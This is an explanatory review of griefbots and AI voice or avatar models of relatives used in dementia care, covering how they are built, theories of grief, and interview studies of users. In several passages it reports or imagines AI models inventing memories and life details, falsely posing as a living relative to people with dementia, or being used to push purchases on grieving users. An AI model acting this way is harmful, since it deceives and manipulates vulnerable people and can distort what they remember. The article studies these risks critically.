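# AI models of people who have died or have dementia: benefits, harms and consent in grief and dementia care

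## What these models are and how they are built

A personal model is an AI system that imitates how a particular real person wrote, spoke, looked or behaved. Companies sometimes sell them as "digital twins", a label that critics dispute. The represented person is whoever the model imitates, and the user is whoever talks with it. Families have so far used personal models in two ways, and researchers have proposed a third.

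Mourners talk with griefbots (also called deadbots, deathbots or generative ghosts), which are personal models of people who have died. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used one, nearly all for at least two months and two for two years. CBS News reported in July 2026 that start-ups build griefbots commercially from emails, photos and voice recordings (*AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*).

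A person with dementia may instead hear or see a simulated relative, either a recording of a family member or a personal model of one. Recordings came first. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a review, describes audio clips that resemble a telephone call and short family videos on a tablet. Families can now also get versions that hold a conversation. KindredMind, a voice app, answers calls from a person with dementia in the caregiver's cloned voice. Its co-founder, Kirstin Thomas, told UsAgainstAlzheimer's that she had the idea after leaving her daughter's dance recital to take a call from her mother (*The Calls You Can't Answer*, 2026). In South Korea, the advertising agency Daehong and Bobath Memorial Hospital developed A.I.ways Call, which copies family voices for people with early-stage dementia, according to Campaign Asia's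 *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*.

The proposed former-self model would let a family member talk with a simulation of a living relative as he or she was before the illness. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, call this a PremorbidBot. They knew of no documented attempt to build one, though they thought some families might already be doing it informally. Building one would take the same technical steps as building a griefbot, so a family could already do it.

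These uses differ in how well the people involved understand them. A mourner who typed in the description of her father knows she is talking to an AI model. A person with dementia may not. Thomas said that her own mother could neither understand nor remember the explanation that the voice was AI, whereas A.I.ways Call does tell its users. With a former-self model, the user would fully understand the arrangement, but the represented person, who is still alive, might not.

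### Grief, dementia and ambiguous loss

Grief is a person's physical, mental and social response to losing someone or something that mattered to them. For most bereaved people it becomes less intense with time, and this can happen without letting go of the dead. Many theorists hold that a changed relationship with the dead, called a "continuing bond", can be part of healthy grief.

Prolonged grief disorder is an intense yearning for a dead person, or preoccupation with them, that persists and disrupts daily life. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual requires at least six months since the death, and the American Psychiatric Association's requires a year for adults. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the disorder affects about 9.8% of people bereaved by natural deaths and 49% of those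 bereaved by accidents, suicide, violence or other unnatural or traumatic causes. A griefbot service open to anyone will have customers from both groups.

Dementia is a set of symptoms affecting memory, language, planning and problem-solving badly enough to interfere with daily life. *Development and Initial Testing of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Virtual Reality Companion* reports that 57.4 million people worldwide had dementia in 2019, with 152.8 million projected for 2050. Carers often struggle less with memory loss than with the behavioural and psychological symptoms, which include agitation, anxiety, withdrawal, depression, restlessness in the early evening (known as sundowning) and repeated telephoning. Thomas has heard of people who call more than a hundred times a day. Simulated presence therapy targets these symptoms with recordings. According to *The use of technology by seniors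 with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care*, the recordings typically contain happy episodes from the person's past and shared family memories.

Relatives of a person with dementia often grieve while that person is still alive. The family therapist Pauline Boss named this "ambiguous loss", in which someone is physically present but psychologically absent. The term also covers the reverse, as when a person has disappeared but remains constantly in the family's thoughts. There is no funeral or clear end point, and friends may not recognise the loss. Manevich and Haber cite a meta-analysis in which grief before the death predicted prolonged grief disorder afterwards more strongly than any other factor, including a sudden or violent death.

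### A short history

The first griefbots mostly repeated what the dead had written or said. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda launched a bot that answered texts with the best-fitting sentence from the messages of her late friend Roman Mazurenko; her team later enabled it to compose new messages in his style. The journalist James Vlahos recorded dozens of hours of conversation with his father, who died in February 2017, and made a "Dadbot" from the 91,000-word transcript, as IBTimes UK's *Say hello to Dadbot* recounts. Fredbot, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil created in 2018, matches questions with quotations from his father's papers. In 2020, after large language models arrived, the game designer Jason Rohrer made Project December, which lets customers hold a typed conversation with a simulated dead relative. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) covers much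 of this history. Other companies worked with people before they died. In 2024 Michael Bommer, who was terminally ill, spent two months building an interactive version of himself with the company Eternos as its first client, Fortune (2024) reported.

Costs fell steeply over the same years. A man named Anthony considered making an AI version of his brother in 2016 but found the price astronomical. Years later he made one of his cousin for $30 on a companion app, according to the University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*. Mourners can also make a griefbot without using a griefbot company. Ana Schultz of Illinois gave Snapchat's built-in chatbot her late husband's name and likeness and asks it what to cook, CTV News reported in 2024. Home-made griefbots like hers may now be the most common kind, at least in China. Of Li and Lan's 26 interviewees,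 20 used general assistants, 17 of them Doubao, a chatbot from the company behind TikTok. However, their sample came from social media, so it cannot establish how common home-made griefbots are.

### The building steps

Building a model starts with gathering material, and the amount varies widely. Vlahos had 203 pages of transcript. The *Scientific American* writer who tried Project December supplied about a dozen of a dead father's emails and letters, plus a 100-word description. KindredMind uses about eight minutes of questions and answers with the caregiver to clone the voice and compile a small collection of family news.

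Someone chooses the material used to build a griefbot, however much there is. One of Li and Lan's interviewees gave the system her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out anything that might shame the family. Another wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. A griefbot therefore starts from the survivor's picture of the dead person, including whatever the survivor left out.

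The builder then applies this material to a language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The simplest method is to instruct a general chatbot. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 bereaved people in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*. Each participant briefly described a dead relative or friend, including their relationship, the person's personality and their way of speaking. An operator pasted the description into ChatGPT, told the model to respond as that person, and copied its replies into a chat window. The team had expected to edit the replies extensively but found that light edits were enough. A paragraph of description can therefore be enough to produce a usable griefbot, but because the paragraph contains so little, most of what the griefbot writes must come from the model's general training.

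With a larger archive, the builder can add retrieval. Software finds the stored passage closest to the user's message, and the system either displays it word for word or adds it to the chatbot's instructions as material for a new reply. The most laborious method is further training, or fine-tuning, in which a program uses many of the person's own messages to adjust the model's internal numerical settings until similar sentences become more probable. Fine-tuning captures habits of phrasing well, but it does not give the model a reliable store of facts.

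The builder can then add a voice. Cloning software copies the pitch, accent and rhythm from recordings and can read any text aloud in that voice. The results are uneven. Anthony, for example, never quite got his cousin's twang. In *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices* (Noufi and Ravi, 2026), 36 people aged 65 and over received weekly AI calls, each in the cloned voice of a relative or friend they had nominated. Participants completed 284 of 288 scheduled calls, but the identity of the voice bothered them more than the agent's persona or its memory of earlier talks. The trial was not designed to study dementia, so it does not show whether a person with poor memory would notice the same flaws.

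These models can also have a face. *SPASCA*, a research prototype for people with dementia, has a talking head modelled on a caregiver the user knows. Face, voice and words are separate components, and a builder can use AI for some and not others. For example, an avatar of Chris Pelkey, who had been shot dead, addressed an Arizona court in 2025. Its face and voice were synthetic, but his sister wrote the script because the family did not trust an AI to write it.

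Users continue to adjust the model after setting it up. When a reply sounded wrong, one of Li and Lan's interviewees typed, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." On an ordinary chatbot, such a correction becomes part of the text that shapes later replies, so the replies move closer to what the user accepts.

### Real quotations and invented memories

A system that only retrieves text cannot make up statements and attribute them to the person. Fredbot, for example, answers with sentences that Fredric Kurzweil wrote. These answers can still mislead, because a tender line from a letter to his wife means something different as the answer to a grandchild's question, but a family can trace the line to its page. The range of answers is also narrow. If he never wrote about a subject, the best match may not answer the question.

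A generating system can respond to anything. You, Only Virtual, for example, composes original replies from the texts, videos and audio that a family uploads, according to the radio station KVNU. The model selects words that are probable in context, and no step checks the finished sentence against the person's life. Where the family's material runs out, the model relies on patterns from other people's writing. The *Scientific American* writer's simulated father mentioned "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which sounds more like a news feed than a man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. He did have Parkinson's, and only the phrasing was borrowed, but a model can borrow facts from other people's writing in the same way.

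Suppose a woman gives a chatbot five facts about her late father. He drove a bus, he grew tomatoes, he called her Bean, he hated being late, and he took the family to the coast every August. She asks whether he remembers the day they missed the ferry. The chatbot might reply, "Course I do, Bean. Thirty years keeping to a timetable and I get us there two minutes late. You cried until I found you a tomato in the lunch bag."

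The nickname, the timetable, the lateness and the tomato are based on her list. The ferry comes from her question, and the model cannot tell whether the family ever missed one. The thirty years, the two minutes, the tears and the lunch bag are in neither. The model added them because a fond father's reminiscence usually has such details, and because the instruction to stay in character makes "I don't know" an unlikely continuation. She can verify the nickname, but the person who could have told her about the tomato is dead.

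One of Li and Lan's interviewees had a similar experience. She showed her AI grandmother an old photograph, and the reply described a windy day when she had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the software had made it up. Engineers call fluent but false output hallucination. When it alters what the user remembers, the result is memory distortion. Adding retrieval to a generative system reduces hallucination by giving the model real passages to work from, but does not eliminate it, because the model still writes the sentences.

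### Choices the builder makes

*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) is the source of the standard vocabulary for comparing these systems. Morris and Brubaker developed it for models of the dead by analysing press reports, company descriptions and earlier research, and did not test it on users. Four of their distinctions matter most here.

A person can commission a model of themselves, as Bommer did. Relatives, employers or strangers can also make one, with or without the represented person's permission, which could be given in a will, for example.

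People may start using a model only after the person it represents has died, or they may start during that person's life and continue afterwards. Morris and Brubaker imagine a busy professional whose AI double handles her routine email and becomes a griefbot on the day she dies. Starting early gives the person a chance to inspect and correct the model.

Models also differ in whether they speak as the person or about them. In an example from Manning and colleagues, a model speaking as a woman called Jenny would write "I love tulips", while one speaking about her would write that Jenny's favourite flower was the tulip. Morris and Brubaker call the first "reincarnation" and the second "representation". Pronouns are the clearest signal of the difference, but tense also matters, as do the name on the screen ("Fredbot" makes it clear that the user is talking to a bot) and whether the model may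 claim to be alive.

Finally, a model can be fixed or evolving. An evolving model of a dead child might grow up, while a fixed one would stay the same age. An evolving model can also be updated with news of events, such as a wedding or an election, that happened after the person died. The longer a model evolves, the less it may resemble the person. Morris and Brubaker list three more choices: whether to make one model or several for different audiences, whether the model is purely virtual or has a physical form, and whether it represents a human or a pet.

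The same distinctions can be used to classify the dementia uses, although they were not designed for that. KindredMind represents the caregiver, who is alive, makes the model herself and can update it daily. The model speaks as her and can therefore tell her mother that a grandson is away camping. A former-self model would be nearly the opposite. Somebody else would probably make it during the represented person's lifetime, and its cut-off date would fall before the illness, while the person went on changing.

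## What theories of grief predict

Theorists disagree about what should happen to a mourner's relationship with someone who has died, and so they disagree about griefbots. The main psychological theories were developed before griefbots existed, when mementos could not reply. Philosophers have since worked out what the theories imply for griefbots, mostly without data from users, and some of the resulting predictions contradict each other.

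### Letting go or keeping a bond

An older view, often attributed to Sigmund Freud's 1917 essay "Mourning and Melancholia", is that mourners must withdraw feeling from the relationship that has ended before they can form new attachments to living people. If that is right, a griefbot is a bad idea from the first message, because it lets the mourner keep talking as if to the person who died.

Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman rejected this view in their 1996 book *Continuing Bonds*. They argued that the relationship changes in character and intensity after a death but does not disappear, and that mourners renegotiate what the loss means for the rest of their lives. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bonds that centre on objects, such as a photograph or a grave, from bonds that consist of experiences, such as hearing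 the dead person's voice as an inner commentary. It cites research in which these bonds helped people say goodbye or settle unfinished business. Many mourners also hid the bond from friends and family for fear of seeming unwell.

A griefbot is an object that produces an experience, so the theory can include it. Under the theory, whether a griefbot helps depends on whether the relationship can keep changing. A daughter who asks her simulated father what he would have thought of her divorce is adding something new to the relationship. Replaying the same phone call every night may prevent it from changing.

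In *Communing with the Dead Online*, Krueger and Osler (2022) argue that when a partner dies, the survivor also loses shared routines for making sense of the day. For example, when someone comes home angry about a colleague's remark, their partner may share the outrage or suggest a kinder reading, which changes what the remark means to them. They call such routines "habits of intimacy", which include conversation, help with managing emotion, and time spent together. The survivor has lost the person who would normally have helped them through a loss. Krueger and Osler suggest that a griefbot that replies in a familiar tone could restore some of these habits.

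Their evidence comes largely from press interviews about the Roman Mazurenko bot. One friend used it to vent about work. Another asked it for advice and felt he was getting to know Roman better, and Roman's mother said much the same. These are a few people who chose to use a bot made by someone who loved him. At least at first, the bot answered with sentences Roman had written, so his mother could learn something true about her son. A bot that composes its own sentences might give her made-up information about him.

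### Moving between loss and restoration

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's dual process model divides grieving into two kinds of activity. Loss-oriented activity includes yearning, remembering and working through the pain. Restoration-oriented activity includes learning new skills, forming new relationships and building a life without the person. Healthy mourners move back and forth between the two. According to Hatherley and colleagues, people who get stuck in one have a higher risk of prolonged grief disorder.

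Hatherley and colleagues count continuing bonds as loss-oriented, which would make most griefbot use loss-oriented too. The prediction then depends on how the mourner already spends the day. Half an hour with a griefbot might benefit a widower who fills every evening with chores and never mentions his wife, but it could harm a widow who already spends her days with old photographs and has stopped seeing friends. A researcher testing this model would therefore need to know what the user would otherwise have done with that time, as well as how the user felt after talking to the griefbot.

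Some uses do not fit neatly on either side. When Ana Schultz, the Illinois widow, asks a Snapchat chatbot in her husband's likeness what to cook, she is dealing with an everyday task of life without him, but she is also consulting a likeness of him. The model has no rule for classifying this, though it would be a good sign if she gradually stopped needing to ask.

### The transitional object

The paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott used the term "transitional object" for the blanket or soft toy that a small child clings to when a parent is away. The object stands in for the parent and makes the absence bearable, and the child doesn't have to decide whether it really is the parent. In time the child loses interest in it without mourning it.

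Manevich and Haber suggest that a griefbot could work in a similar way, by symbolically linking the dead person's physical absence and continuing psychological presence for the mourner. They note that, unlike a blanket, a griefbot responds and produces content of its own. A child supplies nearly all of a blanket's meaning and can withdraw that meaning when the blanket no longer matters, but a griefbot keeps adding new material that the mourner may keep coming back for.

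Taken literally, Winnicott's idea predicts that people will gradually stop using a griefbot on their own. Krueger and Osler borrow the phrase "transitional objects of grief" but do not commit to that prediction. They expect some people to use a griefbot briefly and others to keep it for years. That may be realistic, but a griefbot that someone keeps for life is no longer transitional in Winnicott's sense, and his theory then adds little to the theory of continuing bonds. His theory also fits only some cases of secondary loss, the grief that follows when a griefbot disappears. A child who loses a comfort blanket too early is distraught, so distress at an early shutdown fits the theory, but equal distress at a shutdown after ten years does not.

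### Attachment and reward

The most worrying prediction comes from research on attachment. People separated from someone they love search for them and feel relief when they find them. After a death, the searching continues for a while. Krueger and Osler describe mourners who scan the room when they come home, glance at an empty recliner or reach across the bed. For most people the urge to search weakens as the searches keep failing, but in prolonged grief disorder the yearning stays strong. Manevich and Haber cite work that likens the disorder's neural mechanisms to those of addiction.

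A griefbot would let some of these searches succeed, because a mourner who reached for the phone would get an answer in what sounds like the dead person's voice. This could be rewarding enough to prompt another attempt without ever satisfying the mourner enough to end the search. Manevich and Haber consider such reinforcement plausible but not yet established. They also cite Kawashima's survey, in which a wish for a digital bond predicted more severe symptoms about five months later, although intense yearning could produce the wish.

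*A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) restates the Freudian view in terms of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects those predictions when they are wrong. Someone who has lived with a partner for thirty years has thousands of expectations that include the partner. On this theory, grieving would involve correcting them one by one. A griefbot that answers at the usual hour would confirm some of the expectations the mourner needs to revise.

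The attachment account makes more specific predictions than continuing bonds does. It predicts that users will feel relief during the conversation, yearn more strongly afterwards and use the model increasingly often. It also predicts that the people with the most intense yearning will be both the keenest users and the most at risk. A satisfaction survey taken straight after a conversation could not detect this pattern, because the account predicts that users will feel better at that moment.

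### Photographs and replies

Defenders of griefbots can point out that people already talk to the dead. They speak to photographs, imagine arguing with a late parent and leave messages on memorial pages. If this is harmless, it is not obvious why a griefbot would be harmful.

Krueger and Osler think a griefbot is different and better because it responds, which a photograph cannot do, and because a mourner can carry it through the day, whereas a visit to a grave ends. Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, regards both features as dangers. She draws on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs to argue that mourning normally turns an external bond between two living people into an internal one, a comforting presence that the mourner cannot lose. In an imaginary example she takes from Krueger and Osler, Stella chats every night with a bot of her grandmother Jean. Lindemann calls this a "pseudo-bond"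 because part of Stella's connection to Jean now depends on a product, and she would lose that part if she lost the bot.

A photograph album is also external and can be destroyed in a house fire, so this cannot be a complete account of the danger. The more important difference is that a griefbot supplies the dead person's replies. A widow talking to a photograph has to supply her husband's side from memory, so every conversation exercises her own sense of him. If she talks to a griefbot instead, that sense might weaken from disuse, or she might go on using it to judge the bot. Li and Lan's interviewee who corrected a simulated father's way of talking clearly still remembered how the real one spoke. Researchers could test Lindemann's claim by asking long-term users to imagine, without the bot, how the dead person would answer a new question, and comparing their answers with those of mourners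 who had only photographs.

Unlike a photograph, a simulation can also give a mourner an unexpected answer. Hatherley and colleagues point out that such an answer might help or destabilise the person. Christi Angel, a practising Christian, was badly distressed when a simulation of her late partner told her that he was "in hell".

### Lindemann's case for medical regulation

Optimists and pessimists about griefbots both start from the observation that people use things outside themselves to manage their feelings, as when a runner has one playlist for jogging and another for calming down. Philosophers call such aids "affective scaffolds", and Regina Fabry and Mark Alfano argue that griefbots could serve as scaffolds for the bereaved. *A pessimistic approach to griefbots* accepts that description but concludes that griefbots are harmful. The description therefore doesn't settle whether a mourner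 will ever be able to do without the griefbot.

Lindemann argues that many will not. Her argument has four steps:

1. A mourner lives for a time between two worlds, one in which the person is alive and one in which they are dead. Grieving succeeds when these merge and the mourner fully acknowledges the death.
2. A bot that texts just as a father did makes it easy to carry on as if he were still reading the messages. It can therefore prolong the in-between state.
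3. Some people who remain in that state develop prolonged grief disorder, which damages their mental health.
4. Human dignity, which Lindemann understands as something a person experiences, requires protection from unnecessary psychological harm. Griefbots therefore put the dignity of their users at risk.

She also argues that users lose autonomy if they cannot freely stop using the model because they fear being thrown back into early grief. A company could exploit this fear by raising the price or having Stella's simulated grandmother recommend a T-shirt.

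Lindemann's proposed remedy is to explore classifying griefbots as medical devices. Developers would have to show that a griefbot was harmless and helped people with prolonged grief disorder. Only people with that diagnosis could use one, and only under professional supervision. Newly bereaved people would not have access.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, and Lindemann acknowledges that she had no empirical evidence for it. People in early grief often half-pretend that the person who died is still around, and most recover. For the argument to hold, a griefbot would have to extend this period rather than give people another way to spend it.

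Lindemann's rule that griefbots should be offered only to people with prolonged grief disorder is also open to question. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in ten mourners develops the disorder after a natural death, so the rule would withhold griefbots from the other nine. The evidence that griefbots might help people with the disorder is a television documentary in which a South Korean mother met a virtual-reality version of her dead daughter. The mother found it distressing but comforting and felt that she could finally say goodbye. As Lindemann notes, this was a single, scripted meeting, unlike having a chatbot on one's phone. The attachment account predicts that constant access would harm people with the disorder most.

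Supervision might resolve this conflict. A therapist could limit a patient to a few sessions and plan the ending in advance. But the protection would then come from the limits, which might protect other mourners just as well. The proposal would also be hard to apply, because many people use general assistants or companion apps rather than products sold as griefbots. Hatherley and colleagues doubt that regulators could sensibly treat such services as medical devices.

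### Whether a chatbot can preserve a relationship

The company You, Only Virtual has told customers that "you never have to say goodbye". Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025), in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, take this promise literally and argue that it is false. They argue that a relationship with a bot continues a relationship with a person only if the bot is the same individual as the person, and that it never is.

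They support the first premise with imaginary swaps. In one, Tara gives birth to identical twins and is told that one has died. She brings Sia home, and a week later someone secretly exchanges her for Dia. Tara doesn't notice and goes on bonding with the baby. But her relationship with Dia is distinct from her relationship with Sia, which continues even though Tara and Sia are now apart. A relationship with one person does not become a relationship with another, however closely the two resemble each other.

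In support of the second premise, Campbell and colleagues observe that people can make a bot of someone who is still alive. The bot and the living person cannot be the same individual, and it would be mysterious if the bot became the person at death without any change in the software. A bot also lacks physical continuity with the person's body. They further argue that it lacks psychological continuity, because language models have no mental states with real content. That last claim is more controversial, but the argument about coexistence does not depend on it.

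This argument refutes the claim that a bot literally continues a relationship with the dead person, but as Campbell and colleagues say, it doesn't refute the theory of continuing bonds. A widow can sustain her bond with her husband by visiting his grave, even though the visits don't continue the marriage. A separate relationship with a bot might sustain a bond in the same way.

Campbell and colleagues then ask whether the new relationship could be as good in itself as the old one. Close relationships are valuable partly because each person understands, cares about and chooses the other, and each has a life to share. A bot has no such life, and if asked about its afternoon, it may falsely reply that it has been baking blueberry muffins. They compare the bot to Jay, an imaginary friend who behaves perfectly but has no inner experience and cannot leave, and most people would prefer a friend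 who felt something.

The comparison is fair, but a mourner can no longer choose a healthy relationship with the living person. She needs to know whether an hour with the bot is better than an hour with a photograph, a friend or nobody. Campbell and colleagues treat this as a question about consequences, which only evidence can answer, and they expect the answer to vary widely from person to person.

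Other philosophers worry that users will come to treat the dead as replaceable. Adam Buben contrasts recollection, which keeps a mourner aware of what is missing, with replacement, which hides the loss. Patrick Stokes compares using an avatar of the dead to buying a new pet of the same breed and giving it the old one's name. He thinks this degrades the dead person by implying that anything able to fill their role would do. Shelly Kagan and Michael Cholbi hold that it is better to be pained by a loss than indifferent to it. Krueger and Osler draw on this view to raise the concern that someone who successfully replaced a parent would not feel the pain or learn whatever it might have taught them.

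Krueger and Osler reply that griefbots are too limited to replace anyone. Users can tell the bot about their day, but it has no life of its own to tell them about. Users notice this "thin reciprocity", and it reminds them of their loss. The reply was reasonable in 2022, but it depends on the bot's limitations. A current model can readily invent details of a life, such as neighbours or a bad knee, and the evolving models that Morris and Brubaker describe could continue that invented life for years. Stokes was worried about habits people might slip into later, and better software makes his worry harder to dismiss.

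### Make-believe

Krueger and Osler also reply that users are playing a game of make-believe. Eugenia Kuyda imagined for a while that Roman was texting her, much as a theatre audience imagines that an actor is a king, but she was not fooled into believing it. Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story develop the comparison, arguing that a griefbot resembles an improvising actor who has studied a character, and that the mourner helps to create the scene.

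Hatherley and colleagues distinguish descriptive fictionalism, the claim that users do treat the conversation as make-believe, from prescriptive fictionalism, the claim that they should. Evidence that users are confused would count against the descriptive claim but make the prescriptive one more urgent.

The published cases partly support the descriptive claim. Joshua Barbeau, who simulated his late fiancée, said, "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica", and added that emotions are not intellectual. Rebecca Nolan's case fits the claim less well. She was building a bot of her dead father when she learned that her mother was dying. Although she knew how the software worked, she was tempted to believe in it, and part of her hoped that if the bot succeeded she would not have to lose her mother as well.

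A griefbot's design can also disturb the fiction of talking with the person who died. When Campbell and colleagues tried You, Only Virtual, the bot sometimes said it had been watching Hitchcock films and sometimes explained that it was a virtual personality. A griefbot on a phone may also have nothing like a theatre's curtain or closing time to mark where the fiction ends.

### Paternalism and "normal" grief

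Podosky's 2025 paper on "affective paternalism" argues against restricting griefbots. Hatherley and colleagues, who cite the paper, say that the assumption that bereaved people cannot tell fiction from reality is infantilising and not supported by the evidence. Most mourners are competent adults, and other people do not usually get to decide how they remember their parents.

This is a good answer to the charge that griefbots deceive people, but a weaker one to the charge that they create dependence, because people can depend on something they understand, as many smokers do. Hatherley and colleagues respond to the second charge by comparing griefbots with medicines, some of which are addictive but still useful. But regulators require trials of medicines and often a prescription, so the comparison supports something close to Lindemann's proposal. Hatherley and colleagues themselves defend only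 supervised use, and they consider current griefbots unready for the clinic.

Another objection is that critics often assume grief has a single normal course and fault griefbots for interrupting it. Hatherley and colleagues ask why grieving with a chatbot should count as unnatural if grieving with antidepressants does not. Krueger and Osler stress that grief varies with culture, religion and age. In many Japanese homes, for example, relatives speak to the dead at a household altar for decades. This would count as a failure under a theory that mourners must detach from the dead.

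Lindemann's argument is vulnerable here because she uses two standards of successful grieving, and a mourner can meet one without the other. One standard is a process in which the mourner's two worlds merge, and the other is an outcome, being able to live a fulfilled life again. Suppose a woman has talked to a simulation of her mother every Sunday for ten years, and also works, sleeps well and has close friends. Her two worlds may not have merged, but she is living a fulfilled life, and it is difficult to say what harm she has suffered.

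The objection has limits, because a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder requires distress or impairment beyond what is expected in the person's culture, as well as a minimum time. Someone who keeps up a bond for decades without such distress or impairment does not have the disorder. Optimists can also be prescriptive. Krueger and Osler present the continuing-bonds view as holding that people "can and should" find ways to keep a bond with the dead, but a man whose father beat him may reasonably not want one.

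### What would count against each theory

Each comparison below would need similar mourners who did not use a griefbot, because people who seek one out may already grieve differently.

| Theory | Predicted effect | For whom | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing bonds | Helps if the relationship keeps changing | Mourners with something left to say or ask | Users whose conversations develop over time do no better than non-users |
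| Dual process model | Depends on what the griefbot displaces | Helps people who avoid the loss; harms people already absorbed in it | Both groups respond in the same way |
| Transitional object | Comfort at first, then fading use | Recently bereaved people | Use stays constant for years even as grief eases |
| Attachment and reward | Brief relief, then stronger yearning and more use | People with intense yearning, especially prolonged grief disorder | Yearning falls faster in frequent users than in non-users |
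| Lindemann's external bond | Reliance on the bot and a weaker inner sense of the person | People who would have recovered unaided | Long-term users can stop easily and still imagine the person's replies |
| Make-believe | Comfort without confusion | Users who keep the fiction in mind | Users who know it is AI still make decisions as if the person were alive |

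## What people who used griefbots on their own report

The first evidence on how griefbots affect mourners came from people who had found or built one without a researcher's help. One team interviewed such people mainly in the United States, and another in China. Most were glad to have used a chatbot, and they described in detail why it helped and what went wrong. However, both teams recruited people who already used the technology, and few of them had quit in disgust.

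### Ten mourners in 2023

In *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who had used a chatbot while grieving. Nine were men, and eight came from the United States. The team advertised for participants on Facebook, Reddit and chatbot forums, gave each one £50 in vouchers, and interviewed them for an average of 65 minutes. Three grief therapists then reviewed how the team had interpreted selected quotations.

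Scientific American describes all ten as users of digital ghosts, but only five had set up a chatbot to imitate someone who had died. The other five used Replika, a companion app, as a friend or romantic partner. But one man in this second group had lost a close friend six weeks earlier and wanted to pretend, for a short conversation, that Replika was that friend.

The most dramatic recovery was that of a widower who made Replika, a companion chatbot, his girlfriend and believed it had saved his life. He began having coffee at his parents' house again, and later went back to restaurants. He called the chatbot a replacement for his wife, but it did not imitate her, so his case is weak evidence of how a simulation of her would have affected him.

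The five who simulated the dead used their chatbots very differently. Three were customers of Project December and had spent about three to eleven hours on it. A software engineer had used his own model of his father for five years. He opened it on special days so that his elder daughter, who never met her grandfather, could talk with it, and he stepped in when it could not answer her questions. Another man, who had never been close to his father, asked the simulation questions he could not have asked his father in life. He found this cathartic even though he felt little sadness. The only woman in the study talked to her simulated father late at night, partly because she did not want to repeat the same conversations with her friends.

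Xygkou and colleagues had worried that mourners would withdraw from other people, but many participants said that they still valued their friends and families and that the chatbot complemented them. The team cautioned that participants may have stressed their human friendships because they feared being judged. Xygkou later told Scientific American that the mourners rated the bots above even close friends, but the woman with the simulated father, whom she had also interviewed, said that talking to friends and family was more effective.

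These participants used early language models, which often wrote nonsense, and they forgave a great deal of it. They cared whether a reply had something of the person's character, and some treated its oddities as the dead person's own. But a very incoherent reply "jerked" them back to reality. Newer models make fewer of these obvious errors, but the false statements they do produce are much harder to notice.

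### Twenty-six users in China

Li and Lan interviewed 26 people who used newer models and had talked with a griefbot for at least a month. Each interview was an audio call lasting 40 minutes to an hour. Twenty participants were women, and the median age was 24. Half had recreated a grandparent and seven a parent. One had recreated a boyfriend, and one a celebrity she admired. Nobody had recreated a spouse or a child, whose deaths tend to cause the most severe grief.

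Participants put a lot of work into their griefbots, beyond choosing which memories to type in. One man supplied his friend's pet phrases. Others cloned a voice from old recordings, which took time and some technical skill. Users sometimes corrected a reply that sounded wrong, but more often they gently interrupted the conversation. One man excused his simulated uncle's memory lapses because his uncle was old and "it was normal for him to forget things". This kept the conversation going, but it also meant that he took the griefbot's errors as a sign of its likeness to his uncle.

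Many people used the griefbot because they had nowhere else to take their grief. When one woman told a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend said that what was done was done and she had to move forward. Others feared wearing people out. The woman in the earlier study gave the same reason for talking to her simulated father. She was in another country and used much cruder software, so the motive is probably common among people who keep using these systems.

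Some people talked to the bots about things they had left unresolved with the person who died. One young woman had watched her grandmother suffer and thought her grandmother might be better off dead. She later felt guilty about this and talked to the simulated grandmother about it. "It felt like she was forgiving me," she told Li and Lan, adding that she knew it wasn't real. On another occasion the bot wrote that it wished to hug her, then apologised that it could do so only "in emptiness". She apologised back. The difference between the bot and her grandmother had become part of the conversation, and this moved her more than a smoother reply might have.

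Participants also worried about dependence. The man who had recreated his friend was afraid of treating the AI as that friend and being hurt again. Others became uneasy when they sensed that the griefbot might take the place of living people. Replies that contradicted what users remembered broke the illusion and made some of them step back. If such mistakes help protect users from dependence, more accurate software will remove some of that protection.

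People can be aware of a risk without controlling it. Li and Lan asked participants how often they used the griefbot, but published only how many months they had used it. We therefore can't tell from their results whether anyone's use was rising, as the attachment account of griefbots predicts.

The most unusual findings concern memory. One woman felt that chatting with the bot had strengthened her vague memories of her grandmother. A simple explanation is that the model works from what she has typed, so it keeps bringing up those episodes and she rehearses them, but not the ones she left out.

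Some people also came to remember the dead more kindly. The woman who had corrected her simulated father's way of talking said that she would gradually forget his stubborn and stern side, because she did not want him "to become like that". Some people included the dead in new events. A man showed his simulated grandfather recent photographs of his village and felt that their relationship was continuing.

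Li and Lan arrange these changes in a sequence, from stronger memories to idealised ones to a blend of real and invented ones. The order is a hypothesis, since they did not follow anyone over time. Their questions may also have prompted people to report such changes, since one asked whether the AI had "subtly influenced your actual memories".

### The users who are missing

Li and Lan recruited on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning and required at least one month of use, which excluded anyone who had tried a griefbot once and hated it. Xygkou and colleagues acknowledge that they met no mourners who had failed to connect with a chatbot, perhaps because they had recruited existing users.

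Studies that interview only long-term users can miss many people whom a griefbot upset. Suppose that 1,000 people try one. Six hundred give up within a week, including 100 who are upset by what they read. The other 400 continue for more than a month, and 360 of them like it. A researcher who interviews 26 of these 400 will probably meet 23 or 24 satisfied users, but she won't meet any of the 100 who left upset or learn from her interviews that they exist.

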